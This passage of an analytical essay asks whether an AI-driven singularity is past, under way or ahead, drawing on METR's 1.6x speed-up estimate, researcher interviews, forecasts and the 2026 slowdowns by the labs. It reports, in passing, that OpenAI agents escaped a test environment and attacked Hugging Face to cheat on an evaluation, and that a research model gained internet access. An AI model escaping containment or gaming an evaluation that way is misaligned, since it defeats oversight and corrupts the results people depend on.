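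Outsiders can't do much to narrow the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. McCandlish defends the removal by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That may be true, but readers must then rely on METR's judgement for the 80%, the figure that matters most for judging how strong the loop is.

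A single estimate also can't show whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself, because a one-off gain from a useful tool would look the same as the early part of an acceleration. METR would have to repeat the measurement as new models are released and see whether AI's contribution keeps growing. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it says it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

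## Deciding whether the event is past, under way, or ahead

METR's figures imply that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6. People who accept that number can still place the singularity in the nineteenth century, in 2025 or in the future, because they are dating different events. The claim stated earlier can serve as a common test. It requires at least 100 years of human-only progress per calendar year, a similar speed-up in the rest of science, and a human future that depends mainly on AI systems.

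### A singularity that ended in 1918

The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks the singularity is behind us. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he identifies it with the Industrial Revolution and writes that it was "over by the close of 1918". (In physics, a past light cone contains every event that could have affected the present.) He argues that this period had the features people expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially but unpredictably, human life changed in profoundly disorienting ways, and distance and time constrained people much less. Markets and bureaucracies emerged as vast, inhuman systems for processing information and controlling behaviour.

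The economic historian Brad DeLong has taken up the idea. He divides the change into two stages, 1750 to 1870 and 1870 to 2010, so his version ends 92 years after Shalizi's.

The Industrial Revolution was certainly a break in history. In Hanson's account of growth modes, it made world output double 144 times as fast. But it wasn't caused by a machine far more intelligent than people, and Shalizi writes that markets and bureaucracies "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". His dating therefore fails the test, though he wasn't trying to meet it. He is arguing that people have already lived through a break as large as the one they now imagine for the future. That seems right, but it isn't evidence against another break, and Hanson's sequence of growth modes is, if anything, a reason to expect one.

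### Altman's gentle singularity

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025), which quoted the passage, explains that "takeoff" means the moment AI begins to improve itself. Altman's reason was that existing AI tools already help researchers build better AI systems, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement." He also mentioned two further loops, in which revenue from AI pays for more computing infrastructure and robots build other robots.

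By July 2026 Sam Altman had dropped the qualification, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Elon Musk wrote much the same after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, objected that the agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and that a singularity would need AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The escape is poor evidence for either side because it concerns how hard AI is to contain, not how fast it improves. Jackson also sets a stricter test than the hypothesis requires, since perfectly obedient systems could still make research a hundred times faster.

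Altman's essay contains a better yardstick. He writes that the rate of progress will "obviously be quite different" if researchers can do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, which would be 10 or 120 times the usual pace. Only the 120-fold pace passes the test, and a pace of 1.6 is far below both.

Altman can reply that he never promised a sudden jump. He wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", and TechRadar quotes his expectation that people looking back in a few decades will see that gradual changes "amounted to something big". Several decades of ordinary progress would also amount to something big, so this version of the claim is almost impossible to refute. He did make one testable prediction, that 2026 would probably bring systems able to find new insights, and the year's results in mathematics support it.

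### The next of several explosions

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, agree that the event has started, but they think it has happened several times before. On their account, earlier intelligence explosions came from new ways of thinking together, while individual brains stayed much the same. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand how the accounts served the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They see AI, which is trained on what people have written to one another, as the next explosion in this series.

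Their evidence includes an experiment on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models worked through hard problems by staging something like a debate between different points of view, though nobody had trained them to do so. Strengthening the debate made their answers more accurate. This is evidence about how models reason, not about whether AI progress is speeding up.

Evans and colleagues write that "in a very real sense, the intelligence explosion is already here", and they find it in debates inside models, mixed teams of people and AI, and agents that copy themselves to divide up work. They give no growth rate or threshold, so the test can't confirm or refute their claim. They would probably reject the test anyway, because they deny that intelligence is a single quantity. Counting in human-only years avoids most of that objection, because it tracks the pace of progress instead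 of the amount of intelligence.

Their picture of mixed teams does show a weakness in the opposite view, that the event is wholly in the future because people are still involved.

### Who has to keep the loop going

Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. "We are not there yet," the company wrote in June 2026, adding that getting there was not inevitable. Altman had conceded almost the same thing a year earlier, writing that the tools of the time were not an AI "completely autonomously updating its own code". Both were describing people who use AI to build better AI, which Altman calls the start of the event and Anthropic calls a step towards an event that may never happen.

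Full autonomy is a clear standard but a poor way to date a singularity. Suppose a company's AI systems did all the research at a hundred times the human pace, while people met weekly to choose the goals. By this standard, the singularity would not have happened yet, and it never would if Evans and colleagues are right that people will always be part of the system.

A better standard is self-sustaining acceleration, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. People can still be involved under this standard, as long as the acceleration doesn't depend on adding more people or chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* adopts it as a necessary condition for an explosion through software, and concludes that the gains from AI have not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

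### Has AI made AI progress faster?

Once the terms are defined, there is still the factual question of whether AI has sped up AI progress. That September paper describes recent progress as "rapid but largely steady". However, one of its endnotes reports that the time horizons METR measures have doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with about every seven months before.

The difference is enormous when extrapolated. If the best model's 80% horizon, about three hours in spring 2026, doubles every three months, it will reach about 1,500 hours by mid-2028, or nine months of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach 43 hours, about a week. (On real work inside companies, horizons are far shorter than on benchmarks.)

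AI labour is very unlikely to have caused the change in 2024, because Claude wrote only a few per cent of the code Anthropic merged at the time. A more likely cause is new training methods, such as the one OpenAI introduced in September 2024 to make models reason at length before answering. Horizons may therefore have started growing faster for reasons largely unrelated to the loop.

METR's study of Anthropic is better timed because it covers the period since October 2025, when agents were doing a large share of the coding. It attributes most of the speed-up to AI. The answer to the factual question is therefore probably yes, with a speed-up factor between 1.2 and 2.1. That is well short of a singularity, but it could be the beginning of an intelligence explosion.

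AI's speedup of progress would be an intelligence explosion only if AI's contribution keeps growing. If AI multiplied the pace by a further 1.6 every year, progress would be more than 100 times as fast as without AI in about nine years. We can't tell from METR's single measurement whether the contribution will keep growing, which is why so many people turn to expert opinion.

### What 25 researchers said

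*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Each interview was planned for 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies or nonprofits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing ever better AI until the process needs no human intervention.

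All but two of the 25 researchers interviewed were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research, which is a weaker position than predicting one. Sixteen expressed some doubt about explosive growth for technical reasons, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

These numbers can't be read as a poll. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random. They found some by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through personal contacts. People who think the subject is nonsense were probably less likely to reply. One author developed the interview themes alone, and Claude sorted some of the answers into categories.

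The reasons people gave are more useful than the counts. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements to existing methods, while academics more often expected to need a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics pointed out that companies with investors have a motive to exaggerate, while one PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot". Each side has a plausible explanation for the other's bias, so a judge can't decide whom to believe by affiliation alone.

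Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate. The failed papers from the shadow evaluations a year later lend some support to that expectation. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on release, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. Keeping the models private could make an explosion harder for outsiders to notice.

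### The September 2026 paper

Twenty-two people signed *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, including Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The signatories already agree that the possibility deserves urgent attention, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. The paper also isn't independent support for the published estimates of *r*, because Eth and Davidson are among its authors.

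They define an explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. In the unit used here, a year of progress in a month is a pace of 12. An explosion in their sense could therefore fall well short of a singularity.

Their best-known figure, a year's progress in about five weeks, comes from a short calculation. Chan and colleagues suppose that AI does all AI research and that compute and data cause no delays. They take an average of published estimates for the returns to research. AI software first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start:

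4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Continuing the same equation takes the pace to a hundred times its starting value less than two months later, and to infinity within another week. That last stretch shouldn't be taken literally. At ten times the starting pace, software would be doubling every two weeks, whereas training a leading system now takes about three months. The authors note that this kind of model breaks down in the limit. The calculation is most useful for the early part, and its timeline begins only when AI can do all of the research.

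They give no date, but think it could be within a few years. Anthropic's figures give some support. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

### Forecasts with dates

Several people gave dates in November 2026, but for different events. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He roughly means an AI that can do the mental work an ordinary person can, which is close to the lowest of Chalmers's three levels. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, but earlier in 2026 would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

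The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. He and Legg could both be right, because an AI could match ordinary people in 2027 and still need more than a decade to take over all work. None of the three forecast a hundredfold pace.

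The record of recent forecasts is a reason to take early dates seriously. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

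Todd scored results that are easy to count, such as test scores and revenue, and mathematics is the field where AI has improved fastest. His results show that forecasters underestimated how capable AI would become, but nobody has yet scored their forecasts of how strongly AI speeds up its own development. This evidence therefore doesn't justify bringing every forecast forward by the same amount.

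### Development slowed on purpose

All these dates also depend on whether people let AI development continue. Chalmers thought in 2010 that unwillingness to build better machines was more likely than war or a shortage to stop an intelligence explosion, and in 2026 AI companies began to slow down deliberately.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but didn't ask for an immediate halt. The obstacle is that any company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains.

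OpenAI nevertheless paused training twice. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Monitoring the models also adds about 20% to the compute needed to run them. In September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company again paused training of its most powerful models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

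Anthropic followed on 30 November, although no incident had prompted it. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the main training of the company's next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research projects continued.

These delays are short compared with the research time AI seems to save. A company whose research runs 1.6 times as fast with AI would have to stop completely for four and a half months a year to fall back to the human pace. OpenAI's two pauses lasted a little over three weeks in total, and much of its other work continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) summed up both companies in August with the words "neither is stopping". The pauses are good evidence that a company can slow itself down, but only weak evidence that the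 industry would do so for years.

Permanent rules could have a much larger effect. The summary of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* proposes "a speed limit on capabilities growth", along with auditors inside the companies and the option of shutting down risky experiments. Amodei also wants federal law to include speed limits and a risk assessment before each new model is trained. Even a waiting period would limit speed. Suppose that a new generation of AI now takes a year, that each generation multiplies ability by the same factor, and that the law requires a six-week review every time. However fast the AI researchers became, they could produce at most about nine generations a year, or nine times the current pace.

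Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead propose a cap on how much smarter than people an AI may be, which would rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Enforcing the cap requires a measure of intelligence, and RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is a poor direct measure of skill at AI research, so a developer might stay under the cap and still speed up the loop.

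Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. But according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, he also thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need for AI systems that can defend against dangerous ones. A government that expected its rivals not to slow down might find that reason decisive.

The date of a singularity is therefore partly a choice, so a forecaster should give two probabilities. Someone might see a 40% chance of a singularity by 2045 if nobody prevents it, and a 30% chance that strict limits will prevent it until then. The overall forecast is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. Two people who disagree about the overall forecast may agree about the technology and differ only about politics. Leaving out the second number also misleads readers by suggesting that nobody can postpone the event.

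### What should change a judge's mind

The table lists observations that would favour one answer over the others.

| Observation | Answer it favours |
|---|---|
| AI takes over most AI research, yet life changes less over the next twenty years than it did during industrialisation | The great break is in the past, as Shalizi argues |
| AI's contribution to the pace grows with each generation of models, say from 1.6 to 2.5 to 4, while staff and chips grow no faster than before | An explosion is under way and the singularity is still ahead |
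| The pace passes 100, and medicine and physics speed up on a similar scale | The singularity is under way |
| AI's contribution stays near 1.6 for several generations, or most of the recent speed-up turns out to come from higher spending | Both events are wholly ahead, if they come at all |
| AI does nearly all AI research, but progress slows even as compute grows | The loop fades, and no singularity follows |
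| Ability levels off near the human level in many fields, for a reason that researchers can identify and that no new method gets round | A singularity may be impossible |
| All leading developers obey an enforced limit on pace or ability for decades | It is possible, but people have chosen to prevent it |

An agent's escape from a test or a proof of another famous conjecture should barely affect which of these answers we choose, because either event could happen under almost any of them. The size of AI's contribution over the next two or three generations of models is much more informative, and the companies could publish it.
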